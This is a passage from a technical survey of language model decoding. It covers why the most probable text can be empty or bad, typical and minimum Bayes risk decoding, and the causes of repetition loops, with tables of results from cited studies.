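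- For each prompt, they took the human text and the three best-rated model texts and calculated how many fell within the interval. The share was significantly higher than among pure samples from the model, at the 1% level.
- Texts inside the interval had a higher average rating than texts outside it (p < 0.001).

They also plotted story ratings against information per token and found a rise and fall like the one in Zhang and colleagues' curve.

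### What the tests leave open

Almost all of the evidence concerns text that is too probable. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts contained more information than the interval's upper limit, because every decoder except pure sampling favours probable tokens. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly evaluate texts above this limit. The higher ratings inside the interval could therefore simply reflect readers' dislike of very predictable text, and they do not show that the best amount of information is close to the entropy.

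The information content of pure samples also tends to be close to the entropy, because the entropy is their average information content. If the values follow a bell curve, about 68% of samples fall within one standard deviation of the entropy, whatever their quality. Yet pure sampling had the lowest ratings in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so containing the right amount of information cannot be enough to make a text good.

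The first test partly deals with this problem by comparing well-rated texts with pure samples, but a person wrote one of the four texts for each prompt. If a model trained to predict human writing has learned the distribution well, it should assign human texts about as much information as its own samples. The human texts' closeness to the entropy thus partly reflects the model's accuracy and only partly what readers like. Truncated sampling could also affect both sides of the comparison, because removing very improbable tokens may both improve ratings and make the amount of information vary less.

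It is also unclear whether ratings peak at the entropy. Zhang and colleagues' turning point is at 58 nats, whereas a 30-token text would contain about 94 nats at the average perplexity of Holtzman and colleagues' pure samples and about 75 at the perplexity of their human passages. The prompts and lengths differ, so this comparison doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it suggests that readers of short continuations may prefer text somewhat more predictable than either typical samples or typical human writing.

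### Choosing tokens by how much information they add

In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) based a decoder on a stricter version of the hypothesis. They noted that pure sampling already produces texts with about the right total information, but that these texts are often incoherent. They proposed that each word, not only the whole text, should contain about as much information as a reader would expect at that point. In human texts from three tasks, the difference between a word's information and the entropy of the model's next-word distribution was centred near zero.

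At each step, locally typical sampling calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their information is to it. It keeps the closest tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, rescales those probabilities and draws a token. In the earlier example of continuing "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.21 nats:

| Next token | Probability | Information (nats) | Distance from the entropy | Order of selection |
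|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 2 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 1 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.7 | 3 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 | 1.3 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the method keeps only "the" and excludes the most probable token, which top-k and nucleus sampling always keep. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps "the", "all" and "your", the same tokens as nucleus sampling. When a model gives one token nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero and the method chooses that token, so it still uses predictable words where they are appropriate.

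The team tested the method on stories from GPT-2 Large and summaries from BART, after further training on each task. Five people rated each text from 1 to 5, and the team took the median for each criterion. The perplexities are those under the model that produced the text:

| Source of the text | Stories: perplexity | Stories: rating | Summaries: perplexity | Summaries: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
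| People | 16.33 | 4.12 | 10.29 | 4.31 |
| Pure sampling | 25.67 | 4.13 | 6.46 | 4.29 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 11.65 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 7.07 | 4.13 | 3.13 | 4.31 |
| Locally typical, 0.2 | 14.25 | 4.15 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, 0.95 | 11.59 | 4.13 | 3.86 | 4.32 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | – | – | 1.39 | 4.35 |

The standard errors are 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, so most of the differences are too small to interpret. Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in avoiding repetition. Most of its thresholds kept repetition in stories close to the human level, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling did not.

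The story ratings hardly changed between perplexities of 7 and 26, and pure sampling did as well as the other decoding methods. This differs from Zhang and colleagues' result, perhaps because the model had further training on stories or because medians can stay the same despite occasional very low ratings. The team did not test beam search on stories, so the comparison leaves out the low perplexities where the likelihood trap would be most visible. Some of the perplexities are also questionable, because the paper reports almost the same value for stories sampled at a temperature of 0.5 as for pure samples, although a lower temperature should reduce perplexity considerably.

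For summaries, the most probable text had the highest rating, though its lead over the next-best methods was within the margin of error. Its perplexity was 1.39, compared with 10.29 for human-written summaries. As in translation, the source limits what a good output can contain. The turning point of 6.9 for news continuations is therefore not a general limit on how predictable good text can be.

### Evidence from larger models

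Later work does more to support the rise in the curve than to test the fall. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study, by a different team also led by a Zhang, which found that annotators tend to prefer responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct.

In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) generated 50,000 answers from a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B, using 25 combinations of decoder and temperature, and calculated each answer's log-probability under the base model. In place of human ratings, they used a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Across individual answers, reward rose with log-probability (a rank correlation of 0.38). Across large batches, however, average reward fell as average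 log-probability rose (a correlation of −0.93).

The team traced this reversal to the mathematics of preference training. In the ideal case, training turns the base model q into a new model q₊ that gives more probability to answers with a high reward r:

ln q₊(x) = ln q(x) + r(x)/β − ln Z

Here β sets how closely the new model stays to the old one, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In a large batch of samples from q₊, the average of the left side is close to minus the entropy of q₊. The average log-probability under the base model plus the average of r/β is therefore roughly constant across batches. If β is 0.5 and one batch is on average 10 nats less probable under the base model than another, its average reward is about 5 points higher.

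The negative correlation between batches thus reflects how samples behave and is weak evidence of whether readers prefer improbable answers. Comparing decoders by their average likelihood can mislead for the same reason, since averages can correlate in the opposite direction from individual texts. A single correlation also can't show whether the trend reverses at some point. The log-probabilities here depend on answer length, which Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed.

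Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked language models to choose the better of two short stories. The judges and writers came from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and each family judged the other's stories. With length held constant, the base OLMo-2 judge's probability of choosing a story rose by 5.7 percentage points for each nat per token by which that story was more predictable than the other. Stories in a pair typically differed by only 0.4 nats per token, which corresponds to a difference of about 2 percentage points. The base Zephyr judge slightly preferred less predictable stories, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers fitted a straight line to stories from nucleus sampling, so they would not have detected a fall in ratings for extremely probable text.

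Neither experiment repeats Zhang and colleagues' design, in which people rated fixed-length texts across the whole range of likelihoods. Language models are also imperfect substitutes for human raters. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a bias in which models used as graders score likely texts higher than people do and unlikely texts lower. A grader with this bias would make the rise in ratings look steeper and could hide the fall.

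## Can a perfect model have a bad most probable text?

People who take loops and empty translations as signs that a model has learned something false about human writing are assuming that the most probable text under a model without errors would be good. Stahlberg and Byrne, for example, described the empty translations they found as a serious model error.

A model is perfect if its distribution equals the human distribution p, so that its KL divergence from p is zero and its loss is as low as possible. Its most probable text, or mode, is then the single text that people are most likely to write in a given situation, but that text need not be typical or good.

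### The most probable sequence of coin tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is the more likely result of each toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of getting any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 × 10^−23 | 1 | 6.5 × 10^−23 |
| 80 | 2.0 × 10^−26 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 0.001% |
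| 60 | 5.9 × 10^−30 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 8.1% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^−31 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1.0% |

The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many ways to arrange 60 heads that exactly 60 comes up about 8% of the time, and 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads. All heads practically never occurs, even though it is the most probable sequence for the coin and for any perfect model of it.

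Information theory uses the typical set to describe the sequences that do occur. For sequences of length n from a source with entropy H per symbol, the typical set contains every sequence x for which

| −(1/n) ln p(x) − H | < ε

where ε is a small number. This coin has an entropy of 0.673 nats per toss. A sequence with 60 heads contains exactly that much information per toss, while all heads contains only 0.511. With ε = 0.05, the typical set consists of the sequences with 48 to 72 heads, which have about 99% of the probability. As n grows, this share approaches 100% however small ε is.

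Meister and colleagues, who use the same coin example, point out that the theorem behind this result assumes a source that runs forever with stable statistics. A language model that ends its texts violates that assumption. Even so, a large group of its texts can be very probable together when each one is very improbable.

A sequence of coin tosses can't be good or bad, so Yoshida's doctoral dissertation, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), gives an example closer to language. Every sentence has a name, a verb, an adjective and a noun, as in "Joe eats delicious toast". Each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each. About 66% of sentences consist of four rare words, but the most probable sentence consists of the four common ones.

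*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the low information content of predictable text as a reason to avoid the mode. That is a good reason in fiction, but as Yoshida notes, readers of a technical manual may well want the most standard wording. The mode can therefore be unrepresentative without being bad.

### How a little noise can take over the mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, explain how a perfect model can end up with a mode that is clearly bad. (MAP decoding, short for maximum a posteriori, is the field's term for choosing the most probable output.) They suppose that a prompt has N good texts, all equally probable, but that in a fraction ε of the training examples one of M bad texts appears instead. A perfect model of this data gives each good text a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad text a probability of ε/M. The bad texts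 are more probable when

ε/M > (1 − ε)/N

Multiplying both sides by MN and collecting the terms in ε gives

ε > M/(M + N)

If a simple sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad texts, the most probable text stays good unless more than 10/30, or one third, of the examples are bad.

The team assumes that a scientific abstract has 2^100 good versions, the number a writer could produce by making 100 choices between two equally good options. The threshold then falls to about 7.9 × 10^−30. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad text has a probability of 10^−13 and each good one about 8 × 10^−31. Exact search for the most probable text would therefore always return a bad abstract, even though pure sampling would produce one only once in a trillion draws.

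Yoshida and colleagues call these bad texts low-entropy distractors. The probability of a good text is split among the many ways to write it, but there is only one empty string and only one exact copy of the prompt. This would explain why empty translations were most common for long sentences, which people can translate in more ways. Dividing the log-probability by length is only a partial remedy, because it barely affects how a good translation compares with a copy of the source sentence, which is about as long.

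Real texts are not equally probable. If one good version is much more common than the others, the threshold is higher than the formula gives.

### Noise in real training data

Some translation data contain far more noise than these thresholds require. In Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems, Yoshida found that about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs have German text but an empty English side. If those errors were spread evenly, the empty string would be the most probable translation of any sentence with more than about 256 equally good translations, a number that eight choices between two options would produce.

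Developers can remove the empty strings before training, and any probability the model then gives to an empty translation is an error. But translations that stop too early are harder to find. In one Europarl example, the English for a German line meaning "And the lyrics continue:" is just "And". A model that has learned from such examples that a translation can stop after one word might reasonably generalise that it can stop before the first. Yoshida supports this idea with a 2020 experiment in which researchers used a different end-of-text marker for each position, which makes this generalisation harder. Beam search then produced empty translations much less often.

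### The modes of larger models

Yoshida and colleagues used Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to find the modes of five models. Three have 7 billion parameters: Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it trained further on instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The team had to reduce the search's memory use, and to their knowledge nobody had found the exact modes of models this large before.

| Model | Inputs | Empty modes |
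|---|---|---|
| MarianMT (Chinese–English translation) | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 345M, further trained on short stories | 1,571 stories without their last sentence | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | The same 1,000 | 16% |
| Guanaco | The same 1,000 | 7.7% |

Users would rarely see these empty outputs under pure sampling. The geometric mean probability of an empty answer was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA, 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. The lower probabilities for Alpaca and Guanaco are unsurprising, because their additional training data always contained full answers.

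The pattern of empty modes fits the noise explanation. As the Chinese sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell slightly, but empty modes became more common. We would expect this if the probability of each good translation fell faster. When LLaMA had a non-empty mode, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes for open-ended prompts.

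Emptiness appeared to be the only fault in the translation and story models' modes, but the larger models' modes had other faults. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output".

The number of acceptable answers may also affect how well likelihood predicts correctness. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found that across different prompts in the same dataset, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. But among several answers to the same prompt, likelihood was a poor guide to correctness. One possible reason is that easy questions with one obvious answer tend to produce answers that are both probable and correct, which is little help in choosing between answers to a harder question.

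Training on preferences can also make the most probable text more likely to be a good one, by reducing variety. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 twenty times for a sonnet about natural language processing, and 18 of the answers began with "Upon". When a model concentrates its probability on fewer good texts, each of them gets a larger share, so a bad text is less likely to be more probable than they are.

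### The most probable text of a given length

If the mode is bad because of a few distractors, excluding them should reveal good text that is still highly probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by finding the most probable text of exactly a given length, up to 12 tokens. Longer searches were too expensive. These are some of the results for a Chinese headline about bombings in Thailand:

| Length | Log-probability | Most probable translation |
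|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 tokens | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 tokens | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 tokens | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The empty translation is only about five times as probable as the 12-token one. Across the test sentences, the most probable translation was usually fluent and relevant when the required length was long enough. The team also published 30 fixed-length endings for randomly chosen stories and judged them all grammatical and relevant.

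These are mostly the researchers' own judgments of very short texts. Fixing the length also doesn't exclude every distractor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all continuations had 30 tokens, but some of the highly probable ones still copied the prompt.

To exclude several faults at once, Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one would be acceptable. They then ran beam search with the score

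ln q(x₁ … xₜ) + ln P(acceptable | x₁ … xₜ)

which favours partial texts that are probable under the model and likely to turn out well. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred LLaMA's output from this search 55.0% of the time and its output from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. However, the team used a reward model to decide which training examples counted as acceptable. The classifier could therefore have favoured better answers in general, not just answers without the faults it was meant to exclude, and the team describes the experiment as only suggestive.

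### Noise that harms sampling instead

Yoshida and colleagues also describe a kind of noise that harms samples but not the mode. If each word in a collection of good 100-word stories had a 10% chance of being misspelled, the average story would have ten mistakes, and only about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100) would have none. Pure sampling from a perfect model would reproduce the mistakes at the same rate. The mode would contain no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

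The most probable text in this example is as unusual as 100 heads in a row, but it is better than almost every sample. This example differs from the abstracts because a story can be misspelled in many ways, so each misspelled version has a low probability.

Top-k, nucleus and low-temperature sampling all reduce this kind of noise. They can also suppress good words, because an unexpected but informative word can be as improbable as a spelling mistake. If a collection contains both spelling mistakes and empty texts, pure sampling reproduces the mistakes, and a search for the most probable text may return an empty one.

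### What samples reveal about translation models

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that researchers should use a translation model's samples to judge what it has learned. They trained Transformers to translate English to or from German, Nepali or Sinhala, then compared pure samples and beam search output with human translations of sentences kept out of training.

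The comparison covered length, word frequencies, and how often one word followed another, either directly or with other words in between. The samples were usually close to the human translations on these measures. Beam search output was further from the human translations in nearly every case and usually too short. These statistics are a limited test of a translation model, since a text can have the right length and a normal mix of words and still mistranslate the source.

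To see how widely the models spread their probability, Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On the held-out data, these translations covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the languages and direction. On separate test sets, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and 0.2% to 0.9% for Nepali and Sinhala, which had much less training data.

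The beam search output was missing from the 1,000 samples for between 8% and 46% of sentences in the held-out data. An empty translation appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of sentences, but in those cases it appeared only 1.2 times on average.

Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. Yoshida agrees that researchers shouldn't judge a model by its mode, but argues that low probability can't fully explain bad modes. The most probable translation of a fixed length is no more probable than the overall mode, yet it is usually good. The spelling example supports the same objection, because its mode is also extremely improbable but has no mistakes.

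### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

As an alternative to searching for the mode, Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which looks for a text that resembles the model's other likely outputs. It relies on a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good a candidate h is when y is the reference. The program uses the model's own samples as references:

1. Draw S texts by pure sampling.
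2. Compare each text with all S samples using the utility function.
3. Return the text with the highest average score.

In symbols, the chosen text is

h* = argmax_h (1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

where argmax means the candidate h that gives the largest value, and y₁ … y_S are the samples.

Suppose a model gives the empty string a probability of 10% and each of 18 good translations a probability of 5%. The utility is 1 for identical texts, 0.6 for two different good translations, and 0 for a good translation and the empty string. As the number of samples grows, the average utility of a good translation approaches 0.05 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.56, while that of the empty string approaches 0.10. Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore returns a good translation, even though the empty string is the mode.

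*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) notes that choosing the most probable text is a special case of this method. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, a text's expected score is its probability, and good translations get no credit for resembling each other.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding predates neural translation. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) traces its use in speech recognition to 1997 and reports renewed interest among text generation researchers.

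Eikema and Aziz tested it with 30 samples per sentence. They used METEOR, which measures similarity between a translation and a reference, both as the utility function and to evaluate the results:

| Data | Beam search | One pure sample | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, German | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Held-out, Nepali and Sinhala | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
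| Test sets, German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Test sets, Nepali and Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The last column shows what would happen if the program could use the human translation to choose the best sample. Single samples scored worse than beam search, even though they matched the statistics of human translations more closely. Minimum Bayes risk decoding closed most or all of that gap, scoring better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala and worse for German. The method has an advantage here because it chooses translations by METEOR, the same measure that later scores them.

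The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of samples, so 30 samples require about 900 comparisons and 1,000 require about a million. The method does not remove noise that affects every sample. If all the samples contain spelling mistakes, so will the one it chooses. It is also less clearly suited to stories, since two good stories may have little in common.

### When is a bad mode a sign of model error?

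A bad mode may or may not mean that a model has learned its data badly. Yoshida and colleagues consider the empty story endings a clear case of model error. The story collection is much cleaner than typical translation data, yet the model gave an empty ending an average probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. They suspect that the additional training on stories did not fully replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

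MarianMT's empty translations may also have another cause. Its developers used label smoothing, which trains the model to spread 10% of the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary at every step. A model that learned this target exactly could not give any token a probability much above 90%. A 100-token translation would then have a probability of at most about 1 in 38,000, which is lower than the roughly 1 in 10,000 that MarianMT gave to the empty string. Label smoothing would therefore make empty modes more common for long sentences, even with clean data. Yoshida thinks the effect may be small, because other researchers found that label smoothing generally did not change the length of beam search output.

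A more direct way to look for model error is to check whether a fault is more common in the model's samples than in its training data. A perfect model of the unfiltered Europarl data would produce empty English texts about 0.39% of the time, and a much higher rate would indicate an error. But this only works for faults that are common enough to count. In the scientific abstract example, a bad text becomes the most probable one once bad texts occur at a rate above 7.9 × 10^−30, and no collection of text is large enough to show whether the true rate is above or below that. The probability a real model assigns to such rare events depends mainly on how it generalises.

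Poor samples are stronger evidence of error than a poor mode if they are worse than the human text the model was trained on. Pure samples from a perfect model would be indistinguishable from that text, including its mistakes. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) raises the question of why anyone would need a decoder that steers text towards the model's typical set, since pure sampling already draws from it. One reason, given by Meister and colleagues, is that real models are imperfect, so what is typical for the model may not be typical of human language. The gibberish in GPT-2's pure samples is therefore evidence of errors in learning, which may also contribute to the model's loops.

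## How much of the repetition comes from errors in learning?

A loop in greedy decoding begins with a single repetition. Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again, until hardly anything else can follow. Researchers disagree about the cause and have blamed the training loss, repetition in human writing, and models' failure to learn their training data accurately.

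### How one repetition leads to the next

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in a 750-million-parameter Transformer they had trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model assigned to each word in each repetition. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

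One earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. The probabilities then rose almost steadily with each repetition before levelling off. They rose faster for sentences that were already fairly probable, which are the sentences greedy decoding tends to produce. The effect also appeared in strings of randomly chosen words, so it doesn't depend on meaning.

People rarely repeat a sentence immediately, and in Wikitext-103 only about 0.02% of sentences are the same as the one before. Even so, a perfect model of human text could become more likely to repeat a sentence after each repetition. Suppose one document in 10,000 comes from a faulty web page where each sentence has a 99% chance of repeating the one before, compared with 0.02% in all other documents. A perfect model would give the first repetition a probability of about 0.03%. After one repetition,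 it should give the next a probability of 33%, because the document may well be a faulty one. After two, the probability rises to 99%.

The feedback is therefore not in itself an error, and it explains why loops continue better than why they start.

Much of the copying inside a Transformer seems to depend on induction heads, components that match the current pattern to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever came next. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes loops in which induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other components. It also cites *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) as finding that two distinct mechanisms sustain repetition, only one of which is this kind of copying from context. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*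 (2025) identifies internal features that researchers can switch off to reduce repetition, but says the cause of repetition is not fully understood.

### Is the training loss to blame?

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argued that repetition comes from the likelihood objective itself. The loss rewards a good match to the whole distribution, while greedy decoding and beam search depend on the few most likely tokens. The loss also trains the model to predict one token at a time, so it doesn't correct mistakes that build up as the model continues its own text.

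Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to words that would be wrong repetitions. At step t, the loss is

−ln q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − α × [sum over c in C of ln(1 − q(c | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))]

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. C is the set of tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the actual next token xₜ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, giving a token in C a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 nats to the loss, and giving it 0.9 adds 2.30.

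This version still trains the model only on human text. In a second version, the model continues a human passage by greedy decoding, and the penalty applies to tokens in phrases that it repeats. The team trained a model on Wikitext-103 and measured the share of four-word sequences in its continuations that were repeats:

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity on human text |
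|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The second penalty took only 1,500 training updates and left perplexity almost unchanged.

Crowdworkers judged which of two continuations was more natural. With beam search, they chose the model trained with both penalties over the ordinary one 82% of the time. They preferred it to nucleus sampling from the ordinary model 59% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to nucleus sampling 83% of the time.

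Unlikelihood training reduces repetition, but that doesn't prove the repetition came from errors in learning. Welleck and colleagues also found that the ordinary model's top prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. A perfect model could show a gap like this. If writers continued a passage with "the", which had already appeared, 30% of the time and with each of 70 new words 1% of the time, a perfect model's top prediction would always be a repeat, but the actual next word would be a repeat only 30% of the time.

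The first penalty even makes a perfect model impossible. Suppose only two words can come next, one old and one new, and writers choose each half the time. If the model gives the old word a probability of r, its expected loss with α = 1 is

−0.5 ln r − 0.5 × 2 ln(1 − r)

This is lowest when r is one third, not one half. By design, the penalty makes the model underestimate repetition, which offsets greedy decoding's tendency to produce too much of it.

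A better argument against the ordinary loss is that it measures very little of how a model behaves after repeated sentences. The loss is computed on human text, and people almost never repeat a sentence several times in a row. Xu and colleagues' method, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences and teaches it to make each repetition less probable than the last. If a word had a probability of 0.4 in one repetition, the target for the next might be 0.2. DITTO reduced repetition without raising perplexity, so models that predict human text equally well can differ greatly in how often they loop.

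### Is repetition in human writing to blame?

Li, Lan and colleagues argued in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) that models loop because they learn from human text that contains repetition. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how much each text repeated two-word sequences, divided the sorted texts into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The more repetition the training text contained, the more the model produced under greedy decoding. The models amplified the repetition in their training text more than tenfold.

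Texts that repeat a lot may differ in other ways too, such as subject or genre. The team therefore ran a second experiment on complete collections. During training, they randomly blocked the model's access to repeated phrases in the preceding text, using a rate of 60%. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen words. These are the shares of repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding:

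| Training text | Human text | Ordinary training | Random words blocked | Repetitions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.28% | 32.64% | 22.66% | 2.14% |
| Court opinions | 0.50% | 42.22% | 27.78% | 3.49% |
| Web pages | 0.61% | 67.91% | 52.30% | 11.10% |

Because this method keeps the ordinary prediction loss, Li and colleagues concluded that blaming the likelihood objective is superficial. They argue that unlikelihood training and similar methods work by stopping the model from relying on repetition. They tested this with ScaleGrad, which penalises all words that have already appeared. It reduced repetition on Wikipedia text from 32.64% to 4.44%. Penalising only the repeated words, 19% of the total, reduced it to 6.94%. But penalising a random selection of the same size still reduced it to 10.94%, so most of the benefit did not depend on targeting repetitions.

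Blocking repetitions also made the model worse at predicting human text. On Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26, or by about 0.25 nats per word. The team examined 300 repeated two-word sequences to see what repetition contributes. Almost half were repeated for grammatical reasons, and the rest were split about equally between sequences related to the text's subject and expressions with few alternatives. When earlier occurrences were hidden from the model, only words related to the subject became noticeably less probable. It is correct for a model to give a name or technical term a higher probability once it has appeared.

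The experiment shows that models need to learn copying before they can loop, but copying is also part of predicting human text well. The amount of repetition in the data can't explain why the Wikipedia model repeated four-word sequences more than 100 times as often as people did. Some of the extra repetition comes from greedy decoding. In Holtzman and colleagues' comparison, GPT-2's pure samples ended in loops about as rarely as human passages did. However, random choices could also have interrupted loops that the model's errors would otherwise have caused.

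*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) gives two reasons the dispute has been hard to settle. Researchers who want to change the training data have to train their own models, so they can usually test only a few models with one training recipe, and comparisons across many independently trained models are missing. The paper also cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction heads form at all, which makes the effects of the data hard to separate from those of the network's internal mechanisms.

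### Comparing students with their teachers

Nobody can run greedy decoding on the true distribution of human writing, so nobody knows how often a perfect model would loop. Developers can get around this with distillation, in which they train a student model on text written by a teacher model. If the student learned the teacher's distribution perfectly, the two would loop equally often under greedy decoding.

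In December 2025, Pipis, Garg and colleagues made this comparison in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave reasoning models problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, and generated 20 responses per problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if some 30-token string appeared at least 20 times. The table shows the results for greedy decoding, along with those for a stricter threshold of 60 times:

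| Model | Role | At least 20 times | At least 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 41% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | Student of QwQ-32B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Student of QwQ-32B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | Teacher | 4% | 3% |

The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses, and its teacher looped in 4%. If the training examples were a fair sample of the teacher's output, errors in learning account for the difference of 26 percentage points, or nearly nine tenths of the student's loops. On the same assumption, they account for 6 percentage points of the 7B student's 10% looping rate. The teacher may also have learning errors, so the remaining 4% doesn't measure how often a perfect model would loop. These proportions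 come from distilled reasoning models and may not hold for GPT-2.

Difficult problems also caused more loops. The 1.5B student looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The exception was the Phi-4 reasoning models, which often found the answer to an easy problem and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

The team also examined individual loops. On one problem, about arranging letters into pairs, the student kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. When the researchers cut its response just before the final loop and let each model continue greedily five times, the student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then drew 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained an insight needed for the solution. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations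 and 1 of the student's.

On another problem, the student had already repeated itself several times before the team cut off its response. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from that point got stuck too. A repetitive history may therefore trap a model that would not have started the loop, although that step may also have been difficult for the teacher.

### When the right step is hard to recognise

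Pipis and colleagues explain how imperfect learning could start a loop. A reasoning model often has to choose between making progress, which may be hard, and doing something easy, such as restating a fact. Suppose the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and restates a fact 30% of the time. With greedy decoding, the teacher would always make progress.

Now suppose there are five possible next steps, only one of which is right in any given situation, and the student can't tell which. Each is right equally often. Let q₀ be the probability the student gives to restating the fact, and q₁ … q₅ the probabilities it gives to the five steps. Its expected loss is

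−0.3 ln q₀ − 0.7 × (1/5) × [ln q₁ + … + ln q₅]

As with any prediction loss, matching the actual frequencies minimizes the loss. The student therefore gives the easy action a probability of 0.3 and each of the five hard ones 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the easy action. If that action leads back to the same decision, the student picks it again and loops forever.

In general, if the easy action has probability p and there are n hard ones that the student can't distinguish, it gives each hard action a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, three hard actions are enough to make the easy one the most probable. In the example with five, the student's loss at this step exceeds a perfect model's by 0.7 × ln 5, or about 1.13 nats. So this is a gap between the student and the distribution it is learning, unlike a bad mode that comes from rare noise in the data.

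This explanation doesn't fully replace the other two. The training loss makes the student spread its probability over all the steps it can't tell apart, and the training data must already contain the easy action. Texts written by reasoning models contain many such actions, including restatements and returns to earlier steps.

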